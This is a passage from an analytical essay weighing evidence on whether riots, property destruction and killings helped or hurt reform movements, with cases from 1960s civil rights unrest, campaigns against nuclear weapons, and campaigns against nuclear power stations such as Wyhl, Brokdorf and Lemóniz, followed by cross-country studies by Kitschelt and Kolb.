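The finding provides little evidence about violence in any case. For most of the period, CORE and SNCC were radical because they organised sit-ins and freedom rides, which were disruptive but nonviolent. Haines also argues that fear of groups that rejected nonviolence, such as the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, helped produce the major laws, but the income data exclude both groups. The Panthers formed only in October 1966, after the laws of 1964 and 1965 passed.

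### Federal money after the riots

Some scholars argued at the time that governments make concessions to quell unrest. The studies that Wasow reviews give this idea mixed support. One found that, under certain conditions, black political violence led to more spending on welfare for poor families. Another found that the sense of crisis after riots made white business and political leaders more willing to accept affirmative action. Others found no effect, or found serious faults in the earlier work.

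Riots also led to more spending on policing. Wasow cites several studies that link disorder to larger police budgets, including James Button's 1978 book on the political impact of the riots. He also cites Button for the view that repression could accompany or outweigh new social spending. The Civil Rights Act of April 1968, signed a week after King's death, both banned discrimination in housing and included an anti-riot provision that conservatives had backed.

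Peaceful organising may have brought in money as well. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) reports that counties with an active civil rights movement received almost 50% more from President Johnson's anti-poverty programme than counties without one. Neither this figure nor the studies of riots fully rules out the simpler explanation that places with greater need had both more protest and a stronger claim to aid.

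### Los Angeles in 1992

The strongest evidence that a riot won public support comes from the 1992 Los Angeles riots. On 29 April, a jury acquitted four white police officers who had been filmed beating Rodney King, a black motorist. The riots that followed killed 54 people, injured more than 2,300 and caused over $1 billion in damage. About a month later, Californians voted in a primary election on proposals to borrow money for public schools and for universities.

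In work published in 2019, the political scientists Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared these votes with similar ones from June 1990. They reasoned that voters associated public schools, but not universities, with the needs of black neighbourhoods. They therefore subtracted the change in support for university borrowing from the change in support for school borrowing, which removed any general shift in attitudes to education spending.

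In the Los Angeles basin, the area around the riot, support for schools rose by 4.9 percentage points on this measure. The estimated rise was 7.3 points among black voters and 2.8 among white voters. The Monkey Cage's *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire* (2018), the researchers' own summary, adds that support rose most in the neighbourhoods closest to the riot and did not rise in the rest of California.

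New voters seem to explain much of the change. Nearly 24,600 people in the basin registered in the week after the riot, compared with about 5,600 the week before. Officials had extended the deadline because of the riot, so it had merely delayed some of these registrations, but the surge was large even for a deadline week. The new registrants were more likely to be black and to live near the riot, and those the researchers could trace were still voting regularly in 2004.

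This is a careful study of a narrow outcome. Rioters had not demanded school bonds, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the riot from those of the beating, the verdict or the politicians' response. The gain was also very local, as the same measure rose by only 0.3 points across Los Angeles County. This suggests that voters farther from the riot did not share the shift and may even have moved the other way.

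### Why the findings can all be true

The economists William Collins and Robert Margo, who used April 1968 rainfall before Wasow did, found in 2007 that the 1960s riots also lowered the value of black-owned homes in the affected cities, with little or no recovery during the 1970s. Support for a policy can therefore rise in a neighbourhood even as it becomes poorer.

| Evidence | Whose response | Where | Outcome | Direction |
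| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wasow | White voters | Within 100 miles of a riot | 1968 presidential vote | Away from the Democrats |
| Haines | Donors | Nationwide | Moderate groups' income | Up as militancy grew |
| Button and other studies of budgets | Officials | Cities, states and Washington | Social and police spending | Both up in some studies |
| Enos, Kaufman and Sands | Black and white voters | Los Angeles basin | School borrowing, 1992 | More support |
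| Collins and Margo | Home buyers | Riot-affected cities | Value of black-owned homes | Down |

A single riot could have produced every result in the table. In response, a New York foundation might double its grant to the NAACP, and the federal government might send the city money for both job training and policing. A black resident might register to vote for the first time, while her neighbour's house loses a fifth of its value. Eighty miles away, a white suburban voter who supported Johnson in 1964 might switch to Nixon. Wasow's tests on counties at least 90% white would include the suburban voter but not the newly registered black voter.

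Audience and distance cannot explain everything, since white voters near the Los Angeles riot also became more supportive. The number of riots may matter too. Los Angeles had one in 1992, whereas more than 750 black-led protests turned violent during the years Wasow studied. Wasow accepts that fewer might have had a different effect. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Enos warns against applying the lessons of the 1960s directly to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the destruction then was far greater.

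Which findings matter most to a reform movement depends on whose support it needs. The Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act needed majorities in Congress and a president willing to sign them, so the movement depended on white voters who lived far from any protest. Riots seem to have driven these voters away. A movement that wants money from a city council could reasonably care more about the people who live nearby, but a riot also puts those people's homes and jobs at risk.

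## Campaigns against nuclear weapons, 1945 to the 1990s

Campaigns against nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for existential-risk reduction. They needed rival governments to agree, including a dictatorship that suppressed independent protest, whereas the civil rights movement needed majorities in one Congress.

Nearly all of the protest was nonviolent, so the main dispute is whether it affected policy at all. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Confronting the Bomb* (2009) that a worldwide grassroots movement curbed the arms race and helped prevent nuclear war. Others give more credit to leaders, to crises and to change inside the Soviet Union.

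The crowd sizes below are rough estimates. The figure for Aldermaston, the site of Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, comes from Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

| Campaign | Main demand | Largest protests | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test ban, 1957–63 | An end to nuclear tests | Up to 150,000 on the Aldermaston marches | A 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
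| Nuclear Freeze, 1980–84 | A halt to American and Soviet testing, production and deployment | About 1 million in New York, June 1982 | The freeze never became policy |
| European missile protests, 1979–83 | No new American missiles | About 3 million across Western Europe, October 1983 | Missiles arrived from November 1983, and a 1987 treaty removed them |
| Greenham Common, from 1981 | No cruise missiles at the base | About 30,000 women, December 1982 | Missiles arrived in November 1983, and the last left in 1991 |
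| Canadian cruise missile protests, from 1980 | No missile tests and no production of parts | About 80,000 nationwide, April 1983 | Tests began in March 1984 |

### Scientists and the test ban

The first campaigners included scientists who had helped build the bomb and wanted international control of atomic energy. Lawrence Wittner credits public pressure with President Truman's decision to explore such control through the Baruch Plan of 1946, according to *Confronting the Bomb*, the Wilson Center's account of a debate about his book. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the movement faded as the Cold War intensified.

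The movement against nuclear weapons revived when the superpowers began testing hydrogen bombs. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. In 1957 the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, which used its first advertisement to call on all countries to stop testing immediately. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In Britain, some campaigners turned to disruptive nonviolent action, and police arrested more than 1,300 people at a sit-down in central London in September 1961.

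The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. In *Looking Back*, Wittner calls public concern a key factor in that decision. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the other two quickly followed, and treaty talks made little progress until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

After the crisis, Kennedy asked Cousins to assure the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the United States wanted a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours that December. Early in 1963 the negotiations stalled over inspections. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three a year, believing this would satisfy Kennedy, but Kennedy then asked for more. In April, Cousins spent six hours persuading Khrushchev that this was an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to make a speech offering a new approach to the Soviet Union,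 and Kennedy's speechwriter drew on a draft Cousins had written. Kennedy gave the speech on 10 June, negotiators reached agreement on 25 July, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September.

Cousins clearly mattered, but much of what he did was private diplomacy. Wittner acknowledges that Cousins had unusual access to the press and to political leaders, and argues that leading a movement increased his influence. The timing also supports the crisis as an explanation for the treaty. Five years of protest had produced only a moratorium that collapsed, whereas the treaty came ten months after the world nearly went to war. Kennedy also wanted a test ban because it would make nuclear weapons harder to develop, and he feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

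Protest better explains why the leaders chose a test ban rather than another agreement. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf points out that President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as Atoms for Peace, a plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Protest at home and abroad convinced his administration that talks had to prioritize ending tests. As a result, both sides had already spent years discussing a test ban by 1962.

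The campaign also had an advantage that most efforts to prevent future catastrophes lack, because fallout was a present harm that scientists could measure in milk and children's teeth. The treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to reduce the danger of war. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963, underground, and the world's stockpile of warheads roughly doubled between then and the mid-1980s.

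The treaty may have weakened the pressure for disarmament. According to Peace Magazine, many activists and members of the public took the treaty and improving relations between the superpowers as signs that the nuclear crisis was over. Other activists were exhausted or had moved on to opposing the Vietnam War. The movement shrank for about a decade while the arsenals grew.

### The Nuclear Freeze

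In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple, and because it applied to both sides, opponents could not easily describe it as surrender. In 1982 voters approved it in nine American states and rejected it in Arizona.

The New York rally of 12 June 1982 took place during a United Nations session on disarmament and was lawful and peaceful. Two days later, police arrested more than 1,600 people who were blockading the UN missions of the nuclear powers. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution that August by 204 votes to 202, then passed a non-binding version in May 1983 by 278 to 149. The Senate voted it down. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states.

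The Freeze campaign did not win the freeze it demanded, but Knopf argues that it changed the agenda. Reagan's administration had wanted to put off arms talks until it had completed a large weapons build-up. Under pressure from the campaign, it agreed to meet the Soviets sooner and worked faster on its own proposals. Protest had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began, though campaigners could help again when a treaty needed the Senate's approval.

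Knopf took part in the Freeze as a student, which could bias him in its favour, but his conclusion is more modest than Wittner's. It also fits the dates if the campaign as a whole gets the credit. The previous two years of local organising could have prompted Reagan's proposal for strategic arms talks, which he announced on 9 May 1982, but the march of a million people could not have, because it took place that June.

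A statistical analysis in Knopf's *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) weighed protest against other possible causes and found that it was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control. Wittner similarly finds that governments did more on disarmament when the movement was strongest. But a frightening international situation can lead to both protests and talks, so protests could predict talks very well even if no official noticed them. Knopf's case studies are more persuasive because they examine how officials' plans changed under pressure.

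### Greenham Common and the treaty of 1987

In December 1979 NATO decided to place 572 new American nuclear missiles in five European countries starting in 1983, while offering to negotiate over the Soviet missiles already aimed at Western Europe. In September 1981 a small group, mostly women, walked from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an air base in southern England due to receive 96 of the missiles. They set up a camp, which soon became women-only and lasted until 2000. The women blockaded the gates and sometimes damaged the fence, so their campaign combined disruptive nonviolent action with minor property destruction. Police arrested hundreds of them.

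The camp became famous but did not keep the missiles out. In 1983, voters in Britain and West Germany elected governments that supported deployment. Dutch protesters came closer to getting what they wanted. About 550,000 people, nearly 4% of the population, marched in The Hague that October. The Dutch government repeatedly delayed its decision, and no missiles had arrived in the country by the time of the 1987 treaty.

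The treaty grew out of the zero option, Reagan's offer in November 1981 to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Wittner regards the offer as a response to public opposition. In the Wilson Center debate, Stan Riveles, a retired American arms negotiator, called it a ploy. The administration expected Moscow to refuse and hoped the refusal would win Europeans over to deployment.

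These accounts disagree about Reagan's sincerity more than about the influence of protest. If Riveles is right, the administration made the offer because it was losing an argument with the public. It then found it hard to back out when Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, accepted the offer in 1987. The treaty banned a whole class of land-based missiles, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them.

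But the treaty still depended on Gorbachev. The protests peaked in 1983, when his predecessors responded to the new missiles by walking out of the talks, and had largely subsided by the time the treaty was agreed. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and had new ideas about security. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons himself and was troubled by reports that Soviet leaders had feared an American attack during a NATO exercise in November 1983.

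Supporters of deployment also argue, plausibly, that NATO could trade away its missiles in 1987 because the protesters had failed to stop them in 1983. If the protesters had won, the Soviet Union would have had less to gain by giving up its own missiles and might have kept them. On this view, the treaty needed both the protests, which helped bring about the offer, and their defeat, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to accept it.

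NIPP (2025), an American defence research institute, raises the related objection that disarmament activism in general puts far more pressure on democracies than on dictatorships. A movement that restrains only one side could leave that side with a worse bargain. Under the 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, which doesn't fit this fear. But Western governments had resisted the pressure until then, so the outcome doesn't refute the objection.

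Western activists built relationships with important figures in Moscow, and Knopf credits the political scientist Matthew Evangelista with the definitive account of how they did so. Knopf also mentions some evidence that the Freeze brought out Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. If activists helped change what leaders on both sides believed, both the activists and the leaders could deserve credit. However, Knopf presents this kind of indirect influence as speculation.

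The years after the treaty fit Wittner's thesis poorly. He argues that demonstrators and Gorbachev together pushed President George H. W. Bush further towards disarmament than he wanted to go. Yet the world's stockpile fell by about half between 1986 and 2000, and most of the fall came after the Cold War had ended and public concern had faded. The end of the rivalry seems to have led to far more disarmament than the marches did. Wittner's best evidence from this period comes from setbacks that occurred without public pressure. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and George W. Bush later withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences.

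In the Wilson Center debate, the historian David Patterson called the movement one of several important influences on leaders who were mostly pragmatic. The evidence supports at least that much, since protest helped determine which proposals governments discussed and how soon. It is much harder to show that protest prevented a nuclear war, because leaders' caution could have come from their own fear of the weapons.

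### The Plowshares actions

A few campaigners went beyond lawful protest and blockades. On 9 September 1980, eight Catholic and other Christian activists, including the priest Daniel Berrigan and his brother Philip, entered a General Electric plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania, and damaged two nose cones for nuclear missiles. They hurt nobody and waited for the police. A jury convicted them in 1981, and the court sentenced them to prison terms of up to ten years. After nearly a decade of appeals, another court replaced the prison sentences with probation, taking into account the time they had already served.

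Their action began the Plowshares movement, named after the biblical prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. Activists had carried out about 71 such actions in several countries by 2000. Two people who entered a missile silo in 1984 received the longest sentences, 18 years each.

The group's members did not regard this as violence. Philip Berrigan explained why in an essay in the handbook of the Cruise Missile Conversion Project, a Toronto peace group. He wrote that his brother had argued at their trial that property is something that serves human life, so a nuclear warhead is not property and has no right to exist. Philip Berrigan also believed that destroying a weapon freed the people who did it from its power over them.

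This makes Plowshares hard to judge by its results. The United States built roughly a thousand warheads of the type the eight attacked, so damaging two nose cones made no military difference, but Berrigan's case did not depend on making one. There is little sign that any Plowshares action ended an arms programme. The largest practical effect may have come in 2012, when three activists got into a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The operator stopped weapons work for about a week and retrained its guards. The trials brought publicity, but nobody seems to have measured whether they won people over or put them off.

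### The Litton bombing

On 14 October 1982, Direct Action, a small Canadian anarchist group, bombed the Litton Industries plant in Toronto, which made guidance systems for American cruise missiles. Toronto Newswire's *Almost 40 Years Since the Litton Systems Car Bombing* lists three police officers, five Litton workers and three passing motorists among the injured, but the sentencing judge referred to ten victims. Estimates of the damage range from under $4 million to $50 million.

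The group had telephoned a warning and later apologised for the injuries. It evidently meant to destroy property without hurting anyone. But it recklessly risked the lives of everyone nearby, so the attack counts as violence against people as well as property destruction.

Police arrested the group's five members in January 1983. Ann Hansen received 12 years for the bombing, and Brent Taylor nine. For conspiring to rob an armoured truck, Hansen received a concurrent life sentence and Taylor a concurrent 22 years. Juliet Belmas, who also took part in the bombing, received 20 years for her various offences, but an appeal court reduced this to 15. The anarchist newspaper Fifth Estate reported in *Long Sentences for Direct Action Group* (1984) that the judge was unmoved when Belmas renounced what she had done.

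Peace groups, including people on trial for trespassing at the plant, condemned the attack. The Cruise Missile Conversion Project had campaigned there since 1980, handing leaflets to workers and urging the company to switch to civilian products. The group wrote in its handbook that its members had chosen to throw "neither insults, nor rocks, nor bombs", but the handbook also included Berrigan's defence of damaging weapons. The group apparently could accept property destruction that endangered nobody else.

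The bombing hurt this group in at least two ways, an example of a negative radical flank effect. Vrantsidis (1983) reports in *Converting military industry* that it damaged relations with Litton's workers, fewer of whom accepted leaflets afterwards. The group's own blockades may have contributed, because Vrantsidis also reports that its message became confused when members tried to stop people from getting to work. The bombing also led the police to investigate the group, tap members' telephones and raid one member's home.

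Hansen thought the bombing had helped by forcing the public to confront Canada's part in the arms race. As evidence, she cited a demonstration against cruise missiles two weeks later that drew 15,000 people. But the movement was already large. That April, the Tribune (1982), a left-wing Vancouver newspaper, reported that more than 3,000 people had protested at the Litton plant, the biggest demonstration there so far. The same month, 30,000 marched in Vancouver, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *30,000 Canadians protest US missile tests* (1982). The public had learned in March that the government was willing to let the United States test cruise missiles in Canada, which explains the movement's growth better than the bombing seven months later.

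The bombing did not destroy support for disarmament either. In November 1982, less than four weeks later, nearly 79% of voters in Toronto backed disarmament in a local referendum, slightly more than the 76% across the 78 Ontario municipalities that voted. Toronto might have been more supportive anyway, so the result cannot rule out some loss of support, but it makes a large backlash against the cause itself unlikely. The damage seems to have fallen on the activists at the plant.

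### The contract and the missile tests

The best argument that pressure on Litton worked comes from the company. The bombing had interrupted production for no more than about a week. But in April 1984, North Shore News (1984) reported a letter to employees from Ronald Keating, the head of Litton's Canadian business. Keating said that because of peace protesters, the company had not been invited to bid for the guidance system of a newer cruise missile and had been forced to spend $2 million on security.

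Keating had an obvious reason to blame outsiders for lost business, and the newspaper reported no confirmation from the American officials who chose the bidders. He blamed several years of demonstrations as well as the bombing, so even if he was right, nobody can tell which of them led Litton to lose the work. The loss did not stop the missile, because the United States built it with parts from elsewhere. *Cruise Missile Testing in Canada* (Lee 1994) records that production ended in 1993, after the Cold War, at 460 missiles, about 1,000 fewer than planned.

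The tests went ahead as well. Canada signed a general agreement on weapons testing with the United States in February 1983, four months after the bombing, and approved cruise missile tests that July. The first took place on 6 March 1984. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cruise missiles over Canada put Liberals and protesters to test* reports that the Cabinet made the decision without a vote in Parliament. According to Lee, the government wanted to show solidarity with NATO and to learn how to defend against such missiles. By March 1993 there had been about 23 tests, and the government had just renewed the agreement for ten years.

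Peaceful protest also failed to stop the tests, although many more people took part. Direct Action's members could have cited this in reply to their critics, but their own attack did not stop the tests either.

Violence was so rare in the campaigns against nuclear weapons that no one can meaningfully compare its success rate with that of peaceful protest. Besides Toronto, the clearest case is from October 1984, when a Belgian communist group bombed Litton's offices in Brussels. Based on the Toronto attack alone, the success rate of violence is 100% if Litton's lost contract counts as a success, and zero if the continued tests count as a failure. We cannot conclude from the Toronto bombing that violence fails in general, or from the treaties that peaceful protest succeeded because it was peaceful.

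## Campaigns against nuclear power stations in the 1970s and 1980s

Opponents of nuclear power stations used a much wider range of tactics than opponents of nuclear weapons, from petitions to murder. Many of their campaigns began within a few years of each other, as governments ordered more reactors after the 1973 oil crisis. Their results are also easier to judge, because it is clear whether a station opened, though whether stopping one made anyone safer is a separate question.

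| Station | Main tactic | Violence | Deaths | Outcome | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyhl, West Germany | Site occupation and lawsuits | Little, mostly when police cleared the site | None | Never built | Long delays, then lower forecasts of demand |
| Kaiseraugst, Switzerland | Site occupation | Saboteurs destroyed an information pavilion in 1979 | None | Abandoned in 1988 | Political stalemate, then the Chernobyl accident |
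| Plogoff, France | Mass local resistance | Clashes with police in 1980 | None | Dropped in 1981 | A new government |
| Zwentendorf, Austria | Referendum campaign | Almost none | None | Finished but never opened | A narrow "no" vote in 1978 |
| Seabrook, United States | Mass civil disobedience | None against people, minor damage to fences | None | One reactor opened in 1990, the other never did | Rising costs |
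| Brokdorf, West Germany | Mass demonstrations and lawsuits | Pitched battles with police | None | Opened in 1986 | Continued government support |
| Creys-Malville, France | Mass demonstrations | Clashes in 1977, armed attack in 1982 | One | Started in 1985, closed in the late 1990s | A strong state with little opposition among politicians |
| Lemóniz, Spain | Mass marches, alongside attacks by the armed group ETA | Bombings and murders | Seven | Never opened | Killings, costs and a national moratorium |

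No tactic in the table consistently succeeded or failed. The campaigns listed are some of the best known, so the table probably leaves out many that failed with little publicity.

Some outcomes depended on luck. Austria's Social Democratic government called the Zwentendorf referendum because it expected to win, but 50.5% of voters rejected the station. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a study of anti-nuclear campaigns in 18 countries, Kolb calls the result a sort of accident. The government would very probably have won if most leaders of the conservative opposition had not urged a "no" vote.

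### Wyhl

Wyhl is a village in a wine-growing area of south-western Germany. In February 1975, as building of a nuclear power station began there, a few hundred people occupied the site. Police cleared it, but several thousand protesters took it back a few days later. They stayed for most of the year, until the state government, the contractor and the protesters informally agreed to suspend the project.

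Opponents were also fighting the station in court. Their lawsuit would normally have stopped the work automatically, but the licensing authority had ordered building to go ahead at once, arguing that a delay could lead to electricity shortages. A court in Freiburg was not convinced by this argument and withdrew the order in March 1975. Two years later the court ruled that the company could not build the station as designed. *Atomkraft—Nein Danke*, an article in the American activist magazine *Science for the People*, credited the decision partly to American scientists who had testified.

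A higher court reversed that ruling in 1982, so the opponents lost their case. But demand for electricity had grown more slowly than planners expected, and in 1983 the state's premier, Lothar Späth, announced that the region would not need the station for another ten years. The state gave up the plan for good in 1994.

The occupation and the lawsuit therefore won by delaying the station until the case for building it had weakened. The credit is hard to divide between them. The court acted only a month after the occupation began and might have stopped the work without it, but the occupation brought nuclear power into the national news.

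Delay was an effective tactic because a utility borrows heavily to build a station and earns nothing from it until it opens. One German study that Kolb cites estimated that nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, instead of 14.7, without the delays from court orders and changing safety requirements. At Seabrook, in New Hampshire, police arrested 1,414 people during an occupation in May 1977. Construction continued, but the station's costs rose so far that its main owner went bankrupt in 1988. Lawsuits, stricter safety rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, high interest rates and disputes over evacuation plans all contributed, so the occupation probably contributed little to the cancellation of the station's second reactor.

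### Brokdorf and Creys-Malville

The police learned from Wyhl as well. Milder (2013), in *The New Watch on the Rhine*, writes that they were better prepared to defend other sites, and that attempts to occupy Brokdorf and Grohnde, in northern Germany, turned into pitched battles. Because the Brokdorf protesters faced a harder task, a simple comparison with Wyhl would be unfair to them.

In the autumn of 1976 the company building the Brokdorf nuclear power station moved equipment onto the site overnight, and police sealed it off before the building permit was announced. Two weeks later about 10,000 people came to protest. Large groups broke through the barriers and fought the police, who kept them from occupying the site. The station opened ten years later.

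Yet Kolb argues that the disruption of these years, including at Brokdorf, slowed the whole German nuclear programme. The main parties had kept nuclear power out of the 1976 election campaign, and Wyhl had caused a crisis only in its own region. Brokdorf put the subject at the top of the national agenda. State branches of both federal coalition parties began to oppose nuclear power. In 1977 courts suspended work at four stations, including Brokdorf, where the judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians disagreed about it. The authorities issued no new construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982.

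This is some of the better evidence that a confrontation involving violence helped a reform movement. But Kolb's account does not separate the effect of the fighting from that of the large crowds. Parliament had also made part of the change before the battle at Brokdorf, when it tightened the safety rules in August 1976. The violence split the movement, though its mass support survived.

A similar confrontation left the French movement much weaker. It took place at Creys-Malville in south-eastern France, the site of Superphénix, a fast breeder reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. About 20,000 people attended a fairly successful demonstration there in July 1976. A year later 40,000 to 60,000 came, and some fought the police. On 31 July 1977 a police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a young physics teacher. About a hundred people were hurt, and some lost a hand or a foot.

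According to Kolb, the movement lost much of its credibility and never fully recovered. Fewer people took part, and the radicals who remained turned to more disruptive and sometimes violent tactics. On 18 January 1982 attackers fired on the unfinished reactor building. They hurt nobody and did little damage, and construction continued. Chaïm Nissim, who had since served as a Green member of Geneva's cantonal parliament, admitted his part in the attack in 2003.

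Superphénix started up in 1985 but spent much of the next decade out of service because of technical and legal problems. Its opponents eventually got what they wanted through an election. In 1997, 15 years after the attack, a new government that included the Greens announced that it would close the reactor, mainly because of its cost.

The violence at Creys-Malville may not have been the main reason the campaign failed. French politicians largely agreed on nuclear power, and the Socialists, who were divided over it, argued more about who should profit from the industry than about whether it was safe. At Plogoff, in Brittany, residents clashed with police repeatedly in early 1980, and around 100,000 people gathered there to protest that spring. François Mitterrand promised to drop the planned power station, and his government did so in June 1981, soon after he won the presidency. But the government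 cut the national nuclear programme only slightly, and Kolb attributes even that to an expected surplus of electricity.

### Lemóniz

Lemóniz, on the Basque coast near Bilbao, is the hardest case for the view that violence fails. The utility Iberduero began building two reactors there in the early 1970s, under Franco's dictatorship, which did not tolerate open opposition. A mass movement against the station grew quickly after Franco died in 1975. In July 1977 as many as 200,000 people marched in Bilbao against the station, but construction continued.

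ETA, which was fighting for an independent Basque state, began its own campaign against the station that December by attacking the police guarding the site. One of the attackers later died of his wounds. In March 1978 an ETA attack on the station killed two workers, and another in June 1979 killed a third. Earlier that June a police officer had shot dead Gladys del Estal, a young woman taking part in a peaceful anti-nuclear protest in Tudela, in neighbouring Navarre.

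In January 1981 ETA kidnapped José María Ryan, chief engineer of the Lemóniz nuclear station, and demanded that Iberduero demolish the station. ETA murdered him a week later. Basques held a general strike and mass marches against the killing, but work at the site largely stopped. In May 1982 ETA murdered Ángel Pascual, who had become head of the project, and the company gave up trying to resume construction.

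The Socialists won Spain's general election that October. Their energy plan the following year included a moratorium on new nuclear stations and suspended work on five reactors, including the two at Lemóniz. A 1994 law made these suspensions permanent.

The order of events makes it hard to deny that the murders mattered. Years of marches had not halted construction, but the killing of two senior engineers did. The first reactor was nearly finished by then. The Socialists allowed several other reactors at an advanced stage of construction to open in the 1980s, so without the attacks this one might well have opened too, perhaps before the Socialists took office.

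But ETA did not cause the moratorium. The Socialists had come out firmly against nuclear power after Three Mile Island, and opponents of new stations outnumbered supporters by about 20 percentage points. Spanish utilities had also borrowed heavily to build more capacity than the country needed. The five suspended reactors included two at Valdecaballeros, in western Spain, which opponents had fought without killing anyone. Lemóniz's second reactor, which was less advanced than the first, would probably have been suspended even without the killings. My best guess is that the killings changed the outcome only for the first reactor.

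The peaceful movement's contribution is harder to isolate. The movement made the station a political liability in the Basque Country before ETA attacked it, and probably made local politicians slower to defend it. Kolb cites a view that seems too strong, that Lemóniz became a major issue because radical nationalists exploited it as a symbol and not because the public was concerned about safety. Many people had already marched against the station, although many of them also saw it as something Franco had imposed on them.

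ETA killed five people at Lemóniz, three of them workers with no say over the project. Spanish electricity customers paid surcharges until 2015 to compensate the owners of the abandoned reactors, including more than €2 billion for Lemóniz. ETA used the same approach in later campaigns against a motorway and a high-speed railway, and killed people in those campaigns too.

The threat to Iberduero's staff was credible because ETA was already killing dozens of people a year in a maximalist campaign for independence. A reform movement could not make the same threat without becoming a similar organisation. Lemóniz is still a counterexample to the claim that violence never achieves its immediate aim, though it doesn't settle whether the killings were right.

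### Kitschelt's four countries

The French and German movements both occupied sites, fought police and went to court, yet the German programme stalled while the French one went ahead. To explain such differences, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He argued that a country's political institutions shaped both what protesters did and what they could achieve.

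Kitschelt considered two features of a state most important, according to *Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997), a review of this research. The first is how open the state is to new demands. A state is more open if it has many parties, a legislature independent of the government, flexible relations with interest groups and workable ways of building coalitions around new policies. The second is its strength, meaning how well it can carry out its decisions. A state is stronger if it has a centralised administration, control over the economy and courts that depend on the government.

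| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out policy? | Expected tactics | Expected change in policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | Yes | Strong | Work within the system | Much |
| United States | Yes | Weak | Work within the system | Little |
| France | No | Strong | Confrontation | Little |
| West Germany | No | Weak | Confrontation | Little |

Policy changed little in France, the United States and West Germany, but for different reasons. The French state could ignore its opponents and build what it had planned. The American and West German states could not easily adopt a new policy, but they also struggled to carry out the old one, so opponents could obstruct it through courts, regulators and local governments. Wyhl and Brokdorf fit this description well. Opponents benefited from the delay, since permanent legal victories were rare. Kitschelt noted in 1986 that no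 appeals court in the United States or West Germany had ever permanently revoked a nuclear licence.

On this theory, movements turn to confrontation partly because the state shuts them out. Kitschelt noted that the student movements of the late 1960s had also been more militant in France and West Germany than in Sweden or the United States. Comparisons between countries therefore have the selection problem too, since a closed state can produce both confrontation and failure.

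Kitschelt also considered a rival explanation, that governments with weak domestic energy companies had more reason to protect nuclear power. This could explain the difference between France and the United States, but West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, and both retreated from an all-out commitment to nuclear power.

Kitschelt's theory rests on four countries, too few to show which of the seven or so features of a state made the difference. Because a state's institutions barely change, they also cannot explain why the same movement wins one year and loses the next, or why the French campaign at Plogoff won while the one at Creys-Malville lost. Dieter Rucht's *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), which compares the United States, France and West Germany, found the theory too simplistic to account for the variety of groups and tactics. Because Kitschelt compared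 national movements, his study cannot show whether a different tactic would have done better in the same country.

### Kolb's 18 countries

Kolb tested these ideas on more countries, using the period before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. For each country, he calculated the share of the reactors the industry had intended to operate, whether planned or already running, that were later cancelled or closed. A country that had planned 20 reactors and lost five would score 25%. This is a better measure of a movement's success than how much nuclear power a country uses. Switzerland got 37% of its electricity from nuclear power and Canada only 12%, yet the Swiss movement had stopped far more of what its government had planned. The score does not prove that protest caused each cancellation, though, since costs or weak demand can also lead to cancellations.

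A movement's strength had no significant relationship with the score. France had one of the strongest movements and achieved almost nothing, while moderate movements in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway kept nuclear power out altogether. Movements did best where politicians were divided and the public opposed nuclear power. They also did better when trying to prevent a country's first reactor, because governments had spent less money and had less to lose by changing their minds.

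Denmark's campaign against nuclear power succeeded with little disruption. Campaigners asked for a public debate before any decision, and parliament agreed to postpone the decision and fund an information campaign. In August 1976 the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, saw polls showing strong opposition and announced that Denmark would adopt nuclear power only with broad public support. Parliament formally ruled it out in 1984. In Ireland, about 15,000 people attended a festival against a proposed nuclear station at Carnsore Point in 1978. The government shelved the plan in May 1980, the same month that the main opposition party withdrew its commitment to nuclear power.

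Openness mattered only among the 14 countries that had started building reactors. It is unclear whether this supports Kitschelt, because he and Kolb classify countries differently. Kitschelt calls West Germany closed and Sweden open, while Kolb puts West Germany among the most open countries and Sweden among the relatively closed ones. They differ mainly because Kolb counts independent courts and federalism as forms of openness, whereas Kitschelt treats them as signs of a weak state. Both agree that opponents gain from having many places to obstruct a policy, though they use different terms for this. Kolb's correlations are suggestive at best, because there are so few countries and the causes tend to occur together.

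### Giugni's tests of protest against policy

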